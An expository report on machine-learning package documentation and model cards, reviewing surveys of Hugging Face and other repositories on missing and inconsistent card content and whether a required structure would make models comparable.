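# Documentation standards for machine-learning packages: whether structured model cards can make models comparable

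## Machine-learning packages and their documentation

A machine-learning package, or ML package, is a trained model bundled with the files that other people need to load and run it. Developers publish these packages through repositories, or hubs, which are websites that host the files and show a page for each package. The *Models* page of Hugging Face, a large hub, listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. Huang (2026) reported in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site had more than 18 million users when the chip maker NVIDIA agreed to buy it that September. An entry in the listing gives little beyond a model's name, task, size, date of last update and number of downloads. To learn more, a user has to read what the developer wrote on the package's own page.

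That text is often a model card, a short document that describes a trained model, its intended use, data, evaluation and limits. Developers write these documents in very different ways. Xiu, Eghan and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Empirical Study on the Software Engineering Practices* that the differences make packages hard to understand and compare, and proposed that repositories require one documentation structure. Whether such a rule would work depends on what the documents have to record, which depends on what a trained model is.

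### Models, weights and training

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "goldfish", by doing arithmetic with a large set of stored numbers called weights, or parameters. A training program sets the weights. It repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. The developers choose the architecture (the arrangement of the arithmetic), the training data, and settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of each adjustment.

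Two developers can start from the same architecture and end with models of different quality. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 25,557,032 weights in a 97.8-megabyte file. PyTorch, a software framework for building and running models, offers two sets of weights for it. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the model's top guess is right for 76.130% of test images with the older set and 80.858% with the newer one. The newer set therefore makes about a fifth fewer mistakes. The same Python function loads either set, and PyTorch credits the gain to a new training recipe. A user who knows only that a product runs "ResNet-50" does not know which set it uses. PyTorch also has a setting for the best available weights, but warns that it may point to different weights in a later version.

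### What a package holds and how it reaches a user

Running a model requires both its weights and the algorithm that uses them, and file formats differ in whether they include the algorithm. In TensorFlow, Google's framework, a "checkpoint" generally holds only the weights, so whoever shares one must supply the code separately. A "SavedModel" holds both. Packages on PyTorch Hub, the official repository of PyTorch, keep the weights in one file and the algorithm in a separate code repository.

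Users also need to know how to prepare the input. For the older ResNet-50 weights, the software resizes a photograph to 256 pixels, crops it to the central 224, rescales the colour values to between 0 and 1, and normalizes them with a fixed mean and standard deviation for each colour channel. A user who skips a step will still get a label and no error message, but the label is more likely to be wrong.

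The repositories that Xiu and colleagues studied, PyTorch Hub and its TensorFlow counterpart TFHub, distribute packages for free, and users run the models on their own machines. Commercial "model stores" instead charge for running a model in the cloud. Users can load a model with one line of code. For TFHub, `hub.load()` takes the web address of a package, downloads the files unless they are already on the machine, and loads the model. For PyTorch Hub, `torch.hub.load()` takes the name of a code repository and an "entrypoint", a function that builds one variant of the model. A package may hold many variants, so its name does not always identify a single model.

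A package's name does not always identify a single version. TFHub put a version number at the end of each address. PyTorch Hub had no versioning in 2020, so a user who loaded the same package on two days could receive different snapshots, and the description on the package's page might fit only one of them. Hugging Face stores each package in a version-controlled folder that includes the model card.

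### How a model differs from ordinary software

Programmers have shared code for decades through repositories such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, and CRAN for R. Users of these packages rely on each package's application programming interface (API), a documented list of functions with their inputs and outputs. They rarely need to know how a function works inside. A sorting function either returns a sorted list or does not, so the package's developers can write tests that catch failures.

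A model has an interface too, but a user can learn from it only that a photograph goes in and a label comes out. How often the label is right depends on the data and the training. Xiu and colleagues write that developers judge the quality of a software package by the proportion of tests it passes and that of an ML package by statistical criteria. The criterion depends on the task. For image classification, it is usually top-1 or top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is the model's first guess or among its first five. For object detection, it is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted box and the true box divided by the total area they cover. Each score measures one model on one collection of examples, so the newer ResNet-50 weights may do better or worse than 80.858% on a hospital's X-rays or a farmer's photographs of leaves.

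The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the software repositories did not show test results on their pages either, and users mostly inferred a package's quality from how many others used it. That was reasonable for software, because users could run the tests themselves and read the code, but they cannot judge a model by reading 25 million weights.

This explains the difference that Xiu and colleagues found when they listed every kind of fact, or "information element", that five repositories gave about their packages. Four elements appeared only in the ML repositories:

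- **Algorithm**: how the model computes its output, for instance its neural-network architecture.
- **Data description**: the name of the dataset, the shape of the input and output data, and the preprocessing.
- **Training information**: details such as the hyperparameter settings and the saved checkpoint that the developers used.
- **Package quality evaluation**: how well the model performs.

The two sets of ResNet-50 weights have the same architecture and name the same dataset, but they were trained differently and their scores differ by almost five points. A reader needs the scores to see this gap and the training details to understand it. This information was often missing. Only 35 of the 383 TFHub packages in the study came with an evaluation result. When developers did supply all four elements, they usually put them in a free-text description.

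### The model card proposal

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) recommended that developers release every trained model with a record of one to two pages, for which they suggested nine sections. They were concerned about harm. Commercial face-recognition systems, for example, had made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and people learned of this only after the systems were in use.

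| Section | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training algorithm, licence, contact |
| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and environments (such as lighting) that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them; decision thresholds; treatment of uncertainty |
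| Evaluation data | Test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and preprocessing |
| Training data | The same details where possible; otherwise at least the spread of the data over groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and harms, steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, gaps in the testing, advice on use |

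All four of the ML-only elements have a place here. Intended use, factors and ethics go beyond them.

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards. The first describes a model that detects smiles in photographs, which they trained and tested on CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity faces. The card reports four error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals. The model is wrong much more often when it labels an older man as smiling than when it labels someone from another group as smiling, which an overall score would have hidden. The second card covers the toxicity classifier of Perspective API, a service that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The test set consists of artificial sentences with identity terms swapped in and out, and the metric, pinned AUC, measures how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments about each group. Version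 1 of the classifier did badly on sentences with the words "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while version 5 treated the groups much more evenly.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that if cards became standard practice, potential users could "compare and contrast different models in a well-informed way". The toxicity card makes this possible for two versions of one model, because it reports the same metric on the same test for both. The nine sections don't guarantee such a comparison between models from different developers. Someone could fill in every section honestly for a rival smile detector, but report its overall accuracy on a private set of photographs, and a reader would be unable to tell which detector is better.

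That looseness was deliberate. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that developers may tailor the sections to the model and its audience, let them choose the metrics, and did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. They pointed out that electronics makers describe components by their performance under different test conditions, while machine learning had neither standard stress tests nor a standard format for reporting results. Their card supplies a format and a way to break results down by group, but no common test. They thought that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that cards were unlikely, at least in the near term, to be formalized enough to prevent misleading presentations of results.

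Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*, which Mitchell co-wrote in 2022, reports that many large organisations had adopted model cards. It came with an updated template and a guide to filling it in. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* page, a card on the site now begins with metadata for the site's software to read, followed by free text for people. The metadata has fields for the licence, training datasets, task, evaluation results and base model (the existing model, if any, from which the developer made this one). Both parts are optional in practice, since Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* tells developers that they can publish a model without a card or leave out some of the card's sections.

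### Template, schema and standard

Templates, schemas and standards require different things of a developer, although people use the words loosely for any attempt to make model documentation uniform. A template is a list of suggested headings that an author may fill in freely. A schema formally defines fields, their types and their permitted values, so that software can check a record against it. A standard is an agreed rule on what documentation must contain and how to present it, and it can take the form of a template or a schema.

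| Form | The training-dataset field |
|---|---|
| Template | "Training data: describe the data on which you trained the model." |
| Schema | `training_datasets`: a list of one or more entries; each entry must match an identifier in the repository's list of datasets; required |
| Standard | "Every package in this repository must name all of its training datasets, in the field `training_datasets`, by their listed identifiers." |

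The template lets a developer fill in a field with three paragraphs, "ImageNet", or nothing. If the field followed the schema, software would reject an empty entry, and would also reject "ImageNet" if the list of allowed names contained only more exact ones. But nobody has to follow a schema until a repository adopts it, and the standard makes a failed check a reason to refuse a package.

The wording of the permitted values matters as much as the form. In 2020, TFHub and PyTorch Hub each offered an image classifier with the Inception V1 architecture, and a developer could truthfully have written "ImageNet" as the training data for both. Xiu and colleagues noted that the TFHub model was trained on the 2012 edition of the dataset and the PyTorch Hub model on the 2014 edition. A controlled vocabulary (a fixed list of permitted terms) would show this difference if it had a separate term for each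 edition, but if it had only one term for ImageNet, both records would pass the check and list the same training data.

Hugging Face has a template for the free text of model cards and a partial schema for their metadata. The `datasets` field takes the identifiers of datasets on the site, and the editing form ensures that the entry for a model's task is valid. Hugging Face has no general standard in the sense above, because developers can leave the fields out.

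### The proposal for a required structure

Xiu and colleagues observed that neither of the ML repositories they examined had a unified structure for technical information. Each author described packages in their own style, so users had to read through every description to extract the facts. Xiu and colleagues proposed that a repository should require all its packages to follow a documentation standard with the same structure of information elements.

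The proposal is a single sentence, though the paper's conclusion also recommends more generally that repositories organize the ML-related elements in a structured way. The proposal covers packages within one repository and leaves open whether two repositories should share a structure. It does not list the fields, choose between a template and a schema, or specify what should happen to a package that falls short. The evidence for it is also indirect. Xiu and colleagues carefully catalogued what the pages contained over several rounds, but they did not watch anyone choose a model, with or without uniform documents. It is plausible that scattered facts are harder to compare than aligned ones, but they did not measure how much alignment would help, or for which facts.

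In this report, two models are "comparable" on a property if the documentation of both reports that property and their developers determined it in the same way. Two models can therefore be comparable on their licence and number of weights but not on their accuracy, if their developers measured accuracy on different test images. A required field can make sure that both documents report a property, but readers can check whether the developers determined it in the same way only if the documents also record the method.

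## How documentation differs between packages, and why

Two documents can differ because one developer left out information that the other supplied, or because both supplied it under different headings, in different words or with different measures. The common structure that Xiu and colleagues proposed directly addresses only the second problem, by giving facts that developers already publish a consistent place in each document. A blank field can show that a fact is missing, but someone who knows it still has to fill it in. Surveys of repositories since 2019 have found many cases of both problems, and missing content seems to be the larger obstacle to comparing models.

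### Model stores and package repositories in 2019 and 2020

The earliest of these surveys, *An Exploratory Study on Machine Learning Model Stores* (Xiu, Jiang and Adams, 2019), compared three commercial model stores that had opened in 2018: Amazon's AWS Marketplace, ModelDepot and the Wolfram Neural Net Repository. Two of the researchers separately divided the stores' product pages into information elements, and the third checked the result. They found 20 elements, 13 of which appeared in all three stores. These 13 included the algorithm, the training set and the model's performance, so all three stores seemed to document the facts that matter most for comparing models.

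The stores' documentation was less alike than it looks, because a store counted as having an element even if few of its pages did. ModelDepot and Wolfram set aside areas of the page for the training set and the test results. On AWS, only about 3% of the models came with a performance result and about 20% with information on the algorithm. The reported scores often measured different things, so putting them in a shared "performance" field would not make them comparable. Some developers of image classifiers gave overall accuracy under ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part a model trained on the other nine. Others gave top-1 or top-5 accuracy under two-fold cross-validation, in which each model learns from only half of the data.

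The later study of package repositories, which used pages from March 2020, also found that pages often left out information they could have included. Only 35 TFHub packages (9%) had an evaluation result, compared with 17 of 26 (65%) on PyTorch Hub. Many pages also lacked basic instructions. Only 173 of the 383 TFHub descriptions explained the package's "signatures", which are named combinations of inputs and outputs that a user can call, and only 10 of the 26 PyTorch Hub pages listed the package's entrypoints.

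Xiu and colleagues also found that PyTorch Hub had a fixed place on the page for the link to the source code, while TFHub usually had it in the running text. Neither study supports firm conclusions about repositories today. The PyTorch Hub figure comes from 26 packages, and organizations had published nearly all the packages on both sites, with only three on each from individual developers.

### What developers leave out

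Hugging Face lets anyone upload a model and makes the uploader responsible for its card. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that 21,902 of the site's 55,280 models, just under 40%, had a card with some text in it in July 2022. Three months later, 32,111 of 74,970 models had cards, or about 43%, according to *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

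Liang and colleagues then used software to search each card by keyword for seven kinds of section. The table covers five of these and gives the share of cards in which the software found each one.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

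The cards of the most-downloaded models were also longer, averaging 521 words compared with 191 for all cards, but fewer than half had an evaluation section. When the researchers sorted the sentences in the evaluation sections by topic, they found results such as F1 scores (a measure that combines two kinds of classification error) in only 26.9% of the sections. This is probably an undercount, because sorting sentences may miss results in tables.

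A keyword search can cover a whole site, but it cannot distinguish a useful section from an empty one. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 378 cards by hand. Intended use had a heading in 52.4% of the cards, but the section was empty in 31% of all cards. For training data, the figures were 57.7% and 30.2%, so more than half of the headings for these two subjects had nothing under them. Only 6.9% of the cards had a section on metrics, and 0.3% had one on ethical considerations. Because the sample was random, these figures should be within about five percentage points of the true values for all cards on the site in mid-2022. They are less informative about the cards that people actually read, since most of the models on the site had few users.

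Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, used the opposite kind of sample, one that favoured good documentation. They took 50 model cards from Hugging Face for models with more than 5,000 downloads a month, 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub and 28 from companies. For contrast, they added 30 GitHub descriptions that did not mention model cards. They turned the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues had suggested into 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the document explains the evaluation data. For 18 of the 22 questions, the answer was yes for fewer than half of the 132 documents. Of the documents, 32% described uses for which the model is unsuitable, 35% discussed bias or ethics, and under 10% gave a concrete measurement to support that discussion.

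The company cards had the highest share of answers on 11 questions and the GitHub cards on eight. Hugging Face puts the label "Model Card" on every model's description, but its cards contained about as much as the GitHub descriptions with no mention of model cards, so the label alone evidently did little to make descriptions more complete.

More models have cards now. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, downloaded the metadata and cards of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found a card for 67.04% of them. The median card had 238 words, but a few very long cards, including one of about 2.8 million words, raised the mean to 436. The shortest had 11 characters. The study was close to a full census, so it establishes how many models have a card and how long the cards are, but not what they contain. A 238-word card could give a licence,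 a dataset and a test score, or only installation instructions.

A smaller survey is more useful for seeing what the cards contain. In *AI Model Cards* (April 2025), Mehraj, Cao and colleagues read 90 cards in full from four repositories: 50 from Hugging Face, 20 from Kaggle, and ten each from Nvidia's NGC Catalog and Google's Model Garden. They chose the models that each site ranked as most downloaded, liked, popular or trending. Of the 90 cards, 85 had basic details of the model, and the other five, all on Hugging Face, were mostly empty. About 70 had some information on using the model, but they more often explained how to run it than what it is for. Only 39 had information on training data, 38 listed known limitations, 34 mentioned some kind of risk, and four gave steps to reduce the risks.

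The repositories differed greatly. Nvidia's cards described the training data and process in detail and covered privacy, safety and risk, while most Kaggle cards had little beyond the model's details and use. This sample is not a reliable basis for ranking the sites, because ten or 20 popular models are weak evidence about a whole repository and each site defines popularity differently. Nvidia and Google also mostly host their own models, so their figures reflect each company's documentation habits more than a repository's policy.

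Two surveys focus on models that people use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a card and 425 had an explicit licence. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to extract facts about 97,940 models into a machine-readable inventory, and found a licence for 73% of them, a dataset for 39% and hyperparameters for 25%. The software may have missed datasets that developers named only in passing, so a careful manual search could find somewhat more. The sample excludes models with 100 downloads or fewer, which make up about 97% of the site. An earlier survey of 159,000 models by Pepe and colleagues, summarized in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found a licence for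 only 32% and training datasets for 14%.

Two models can be compared on a fact only if it is documented for both, so comparison is possible less often than these rates suggest. If developers filled in the fields independently, both models in a random pair from the sample of 97,940 would have a licence listed in just over half of cases, a dataset in about 15% and hyperparameters in about 6%. These estimates are rough, because a developer who names the dataset for one model tends to name it for the next. A different layout would not help with the remaining pairs, where the fact is missing for at least one model.

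The most-downloaded models in the 2022 data had fuller cards than the rest, and *AdaQE-CG* (2026), which scores cards with a completeness index, also finds that more popular models tend to have more complete cards. Among popular models, however, the link seems to vanish. Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference between the top 100 models and the next 270, and Chae and colleagues found that downloads predicted almost none of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained. Users can probably rely on popularity to distinguish maintained models from the many neglected ones, but not to judge which of two well-known models has the better card.

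The surveys disagree most about evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards, whereas 15.4% of cards had an evaluation section in 2022. The two surveys used different methods, so these figures don't show a sixfold improvement in three years. The 2022 figure covers every card on the site, while the Atlas covers 100 cards described only as diverse in type, size and setting. The Atlas also counted a category as present even if the card mentioned it superficially. In the 2025 survey of 90 cards, whose method falls between these two, fewer than half had evaluation data or results.

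### The same facts in different forms

Readers still have to find the facts that developers do supply. Mehraj and colleagues compared the headings in their 90 cards with those in the original model card proposal. Each number below is a count of cards.

| Section in the proposal | Same heading | Similar heading | Different heading, or none | Examples of other headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | 38 | 26 | 21 | Model description, Overview, Model facts |
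| Intended use | 17 | 49 | 6 | Example use, Usage, How to use |
| Training data | 16 | 20 | 3 | Training, Dataset and training |
| Evaluation data | 5 | 7 | 22 | Evaluation results, Performance, Benchmarks |
| Quantitative analyses | 0 | 29 | 9 | Evaluation results, Performance, Test result |

Some of this variety is harmless, because a person can see that "Model description" and "Model details" mean the same thing, and a repository could map one to the other automatically. The last two rows are harder to map. The proposal separates the test data from the results, but developers often put both under "Performance" or "Evaluation results", so a program looking for the test dataset has to search the text.

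The Atlas, by Mamirov and colleagues, counted far more names, with 947 distinct section names across 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five leading commercial and open models. The researchers used software to group similar names and found 97 for information on usage, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and 8 for the licence. The total overstates how inconsistent the naming is, since many of the 947 sections must cover subjects that other cards do not discuss at all. The 97 names for usage are better evidence of inconsistency, though they may also cover different subjects. "How to use" usually introduces a few lines of code, while "Intended use" should tell the reader which purposes the developer had in mind, so merging the two sections would lose that distinction.

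The same heading can also cover different content in different cards. In the 2022 sample of 378 cards, 21.6% had a model details section whose content did not match what the model card standard asks for there. Use of the "Factors" section differs even more from the original proposal, which meant it for influences such as age or lighting. The only relevant factors Mehraj and colleagues found in their 90 cards were hardware and software.

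Two developers can also answer the same question with very different precision. One of the 22 questions in the 2023 audit was whether the document describes the inputs the model should work on. The card for a Dutch language model passed because it implied that the input is Dutch text, although it didn't specify whether that means news, reviews or social media posts. The card for Nvidia's PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images, also passed. Nvidia specified colour images of 960 by 544 pixels and warned that the model may fail in the dark and on objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden. A survey that counts answers treats these cards as equal, and so would a schema with a single free-text field for describing inputs.

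Some facts are documented only outside the card. Bhat and colleagues found that 45 of their 132 documents linked to an academic paper without summarizing its key information. Nvidia spreads its documentation over several pages and covers bias, privacy and safety on one called "Model Card++". A reader who opens only the overview would wrongly conclude that Nvidia had omitted these subjects.

### Why the documents differ

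The most direct cause of these differences is the file format. Hugging Face displays a file called README.md as the model card (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026, *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*). README files come from ordinary programming, where a project's author uses one to introduce the code in whatever way seems helpful. Apart from optional metadata at the top, the format imposes no order, headings or length. In 15 of the 90 cards from 2025, the developer described the model in free text, without a dedicated section.

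Larger organizations, such as Nvidia and Google, have used this freedom to create their own templates. Mehraj and colleagues found that cards from the same organization or model family mostly look alike. Chae and colleagues converted the text of 500 cards into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and found that the cards grouped by developer, not by popularity. Toma and colleagues considered this resemblance a source of bias, so they kept only one card per organization, which reduced their sample from 176 cards to 61. Company templates therefore make it easier to compare models from the same company, but they don't help users choose between companies.

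Documentation can vary even within a company. The sample from Google's Model Garden included three cards for the Gemma family and seven for the Gemini family, and the Gemma cards were more complete. The Gemini cards departed from Google's own recommended template, even though Google researchers had introduced the model card. The survey gives no reason. One plausible explanation is that people who download Gemma and run it themselves need to know more about it than people who use Gemini on Google's servers. Google may also have more to protect in Gemini. Or the details may have been published elsewhere. The Atlas lists detailed sections on training data, architecture and safety tests in Google's documentation for a later model, Gemini 3.

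Differences in audience probably explain much of the variation in documentation, although the evidence is indirect. *Toward Enhanced Reusability* (Labou, Pennington and colleagues, 2024) compared the metadata fields of eight repositories that host machine-learning material, mostly datasets. Five were general research archives, such as Zenodo and Dryad, and three specialized in machine learning. Each group lacked many of the other's basic fields. The general archives were better at providing permanent identifiers, citations, clear licences and links to related work, which librarians and scholars need. The specialist sites had fields for the task and the number of examples in a dataset, which matter to someone about to train a model.

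In the 2023 audit, 44% of the Hugging Face cards described the model only as an implementation of a particular academic paper and linked to it. That may be enough for a researcher who knows the paper, but a software developer who wants to sort customer emails would have to read an article written for specialists, and might still not learn whether the model suits the job.

Researchers infer that commercial secrecy is one cause of these differences, but they have not measured its effect. Mamirov and colleagues argue that detailed documentation can expose a company's training methods and data sources to competitors. The model stores of 2019 partly fit this account. Most sellers on AWS were commercial companies, and few disclosed the algorithm, while Wolfram and ModelDepot mostly offered research prototypes and open-source models with fuller descriptions. But secrecy does not explain why so few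 AWS sellers published a test score, which a company with a good product should want to advertise. It also fits poorly with the 2023 audit, in which company cards were the fullest on half of the questions. Secrecy more likely explains gaps in particular fields, especially training data, than thin cards in general.

Writing documentation takes time. For an experiment on downloads, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Liang and colleagues report that a card of about 600 words took 40 minutes on average. That is not long for an important model, but it adds up for someone who uploads dozens of variants. The figure presumably excludes the time needed to run new tests, which an evaluation section may require and which would take longer than the writing. Bhat and colleagues, who went on to build a tool that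 prompts developers to write documentation as they work, attribute the neglect of documentation to competing priorities, such as getting a product to market quickly.

Environmental impact was the rarest section in the 2022 survey, appearing in only 639 of the 32,111 cards. In 542 of those, the text matched what two automatic training tools write by themselves, so most developers who documented their model's carbon emissions had done so without any effort. This supports the argument that documentation depends on how much effort it takes. Training details may also take little effort, because a training program already has them on file, and this could be one reason why developers filled in the training section most often. Developers have to write about what a model should not be used for themselves, because no comparable program can supply that information.

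Automation matters most for derivative models, which people make by further training, merging, compressing or similarly changing an existing model. Toma and colleagues note that a derivative's card often extends its base model's card. For example, the card for a compressed version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model combines text about the original with text about the compression. Laufer and colleagues compared the cards of parent and child models across the whole site. On average, the parent's card was about twice as long as the child's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contained the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". They found these phrases only in the cards of further-trained models and adapters (small sets of additional weights), and suggest that the software for making such models writes the text.

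Copying and automation make cards more uniform without making them more informative. They may account for part of the rise in the share of models with a card, from about 40% in 2022 to 67% in 2025. Copying a base model's test score can also mislead readers, because further training or compression can change how the model performs. A reader who sees the same score on both cards may conclude that the two models perform equally well, even though nobody has tested the modified one.

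Finally, nobody requires developers to document their packages better. Bhat and colleagues state that Hugging Face did not check the content or structure of a card when a developer published a model, and none of the three model stores in the 2019 study had a public policy for reviewing submissions. The lack of checks is well documented, but the claim that it causes the gaps is an inference, and two findings complicate it. TFHub and PyTorch Hub accepted new packages through GitHub pull requests, which usually go through a review before publication. Yet 91% of the TFHub packages still had no evaluation result, so a review evidently helps only if the reviewers insist on the missing information.

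For dataset cards, Hugging Face did enforce a standard set of main headings. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues examined 321 of these cards and found every main heading in place, but only 17% had any content in the section on how the developers had created the dataset, and only 9% in the section on what to consider before using it.

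## What people choosing a model need to know

A repository can require the same headings on every model card, but a heading is worth requiring only if readers need the information under it. Surveys of existing cards cannot show what readers need, because most of them check the cards against the original nine-section proposal or a similar list. Evidence about readers' needs comes from interviews with people who choose models, a survey of scientists, and the questions users post on models' pages.

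### How engineers choose

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 people who use models from Hugging Face, most of them engineers. The participants were experienced users recruited from the site's most active contributors, and each had uploaded at least four models.

The participants described much the same process. They first define the task, including its inputs and outputs, the delay they can tolerate, the size of model they can run and the licence they need. They then decide whether an existing model will do. If so, they look for a suitable architecture and choose among the packages that implement it. They download a few candidates, usually fine-tune them (train them further on their own examples), compare how well the models do the job, and deploy the best one. They may return to an earlier step if they run into problems,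 for example when a model turns out to be too large for a small team's machines or hard to run on a phone.

These engineers need documentation to decide which few models are worth testing, and then to get those models running. They test those models themselves, so they don't need documentation to identify the best one. Comparable documentation should matter most while they draw up the shortlist, since nobody can download and fine-tune hundreds of models.

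Jiang and colleagues also asked engineers which facts help them choose a model. Some answers concerned a model's origins, such as its dataset, architecture and training logs. To reproduce a model's results, the engineers wanted the training scripts, hyperparameters and hardware details. To judge whether they could move it to a new setting, they wanted to know its latency (the delay before an answer), supported frameworks, licence and running costs. Four participants asked for more detail about datasets because "different authors process data differently, so it cannot be easily compared".

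Ten of the 12 interviewees complained of missing details, and nine said that a model's actual performance often differs from what its developer claims. Two had sometimes failed to get the published results even though they followed the published steps with the same data and even the same hardware. Requiring a field could reduce the number of missing details, but checking that it is filled in would not detect a score that nobody can reproduce. The interviews show that experienced users commonly encounter both problems, but 12 are too few to show how often either occurs across the site.

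### What users ask

In *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2025) studied the discussion threads on Hugging Face's model pages. They collected 23,188 threads from May 2022 to January 2024 and dropped those that were hidden, very short or not in English, along with threads about models with no likes or no downloads. A language model then picked out 11,278 threads that contained a question. On a sample they had labelled by hand, it was right 94% of the time.

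Software sorted about two thirds of these threads into 31 topics. The largest topics included requests for compressed versions of a model (616 threads), errors in loading a model (523), problems with GPU memory (521) and maximum input length (515). Licences accounted for 310 threads and evaluation for 186.

The researchers also read a random sample of threads and matched each of the 419 questions they found to the part of the original model card template where its answer would belong. The table leaves out about 40 questions that fell outside the main groups.

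| Subject of the question | Questions | Does the template have a place for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model details, such as training method, code, licence and architecture | 88 | Yes |
| Suitable and unsuitable uses | 38 | Yes |
| Training data | 27 | Yes |
| Test data, metrics and results | 25 | Yes |
| How to load, prompt or run the model | 82 | No |
| Particular errors | 41 | No |
| Future versions | 36 | No |
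| How to fine-tune the model or train a similar one | 25 | No |
| Memory and hardware | 19 | No |

The template has a place to answer 178 of the questions, or 42.5%. Toma and colleagues recommend adding sections on how to use the model and on hardware requirements, because users repeatedly asked how to format a prompt, how to load the model and what kind of machine they would need. These additions would raise the share to about two thirds. Errors and fine-tuning depend too much on each user's circumstances for a card to cover fully, so the researchers suggest a separate tutorial.

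Those shares are upper limits, because developers may leave the sections empty and readers may miss what is there. Users asked 22 of the questions even though the answer was already available, in some cases in the tags on the model's page or in the card of its base model.

Missing information can delay users for a long time. Nearly 29% of the threads were still open with no reply. (The paper's abstract gives 40.1%, which is the share among open threads only.) Threads that the model's developers did not join typically got no reply, which suggests that other users often cannot supply the missing information.

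The threads are better evidence about running a model than about choosing one, because someone who posts a question has usually picked the model already. People who rejected a model because its card had no test results don't appear in the threads, so test results could matter a lot even though few questions are about them. In the sample, users asked seven times how a model differs from others and three times which model would suit their needs.

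### Readers from other fields

Many people who use models have no formal training in machine learning. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, showed 20 such analysts the card of a sentiment analysis model, which labels sentences as positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it was a general text classifier and could not predict its outputs, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. The analysts struggled partly because the developers had built the model from another one, DistilBERT, so readers had to combine information from two cards.

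One analyst expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of searching. Another imagined having six or seven cards open at once, mainly to rule models out, which resembles the engineers' shortlist. But these readers first need a sentence in ordinary language saying what goes into the model and what comes out. They also struggled with the section on unintended uses. One analyst agreed that the subject was important but did not know how to recognise an unintended use.

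Scientists may know what they want from a model but be unable to run it. Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026), in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, surveyed 11 researchers at a conservation monitoring centre before reviewing 89 models that analyse satellite images and similar data about the Earth. Of these, 26 came without trained weights and 19 had weights but minimal guidance on setting them up. Over half therefore required considerable technical skill to use. Only six offered a graphical interface or a service hosted by the provider.

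Ten of the researchers said what would matter most for trusting a model's output in a publication or policy recommendation. Five chose a clear view of where the model is confident and where it is uncertain, while three chose high accuracy on benchmarks (standard tests). None of the 63 models that had weights or some other form of access came with a documented way to estimate the uncertainty of a prediction, but 97% came with the code and data to replicate their benchmark results. A high overall score on a model card would not help an ecologist decide which parts of a forest map to check on foot.

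One researcher who had worked with Google's AlphaEarth model said that it was hard to find good training data that did not rely on remote sensing, and that data that did might already have been used to train the model. To rule out this overlap, a user needs to know exactly what data the developers trained the model on, including its sources.

The survey is too small to represent scientists in general. Its participants still rated the importance of benchmark performance at 6.0 out of 7, so they seem to want uncertainty estimates as well as benchmark scores. Two members of the research team helped develop Tessera, one of the top-rated models, which is a reason to treat the ratings of individual models with care. It hardly affects the finding on uncertainty, because Tessera also lacks documented uncertainty estimates.

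Young and colleagues propose adding usability fields to model cards. One field would place each model on a six-level access scale, from source code alone to a graphical interface. In a trial on 20 models, two raters agreed on 93% of their ratings across all the usability questions. They had the most trouble with the access scale, because they drew the line between two neighbouring levels differently until they discussed it. A fixed list of levels can make models comparable on ease of use, but only if the definitions are clear enough for different people to apply them the same way.

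### What deployers may need without asking

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside its developer's control. Chae and colleagues argue that people who deploy these models learn too little about safety from model cards. They often cannot find out which other models helped train the one they are using, for instance by generating training examples or scoring its answers. They may not learn how the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests, or whether humans or another AI system judged the refusals. A card may include a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" but describe no tests, so a deployer cannot tell whether a role-play prompt or a long conversation would get past the model's safeguards.

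The limits on permitted use can also be hard to find. Only 106 of the 500 popular models in the study had an acceptable use policy mentioned in their cards or licence terms. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the cards do not refer to it, so a deployer who reads only the card and the permissive licence would miss it.

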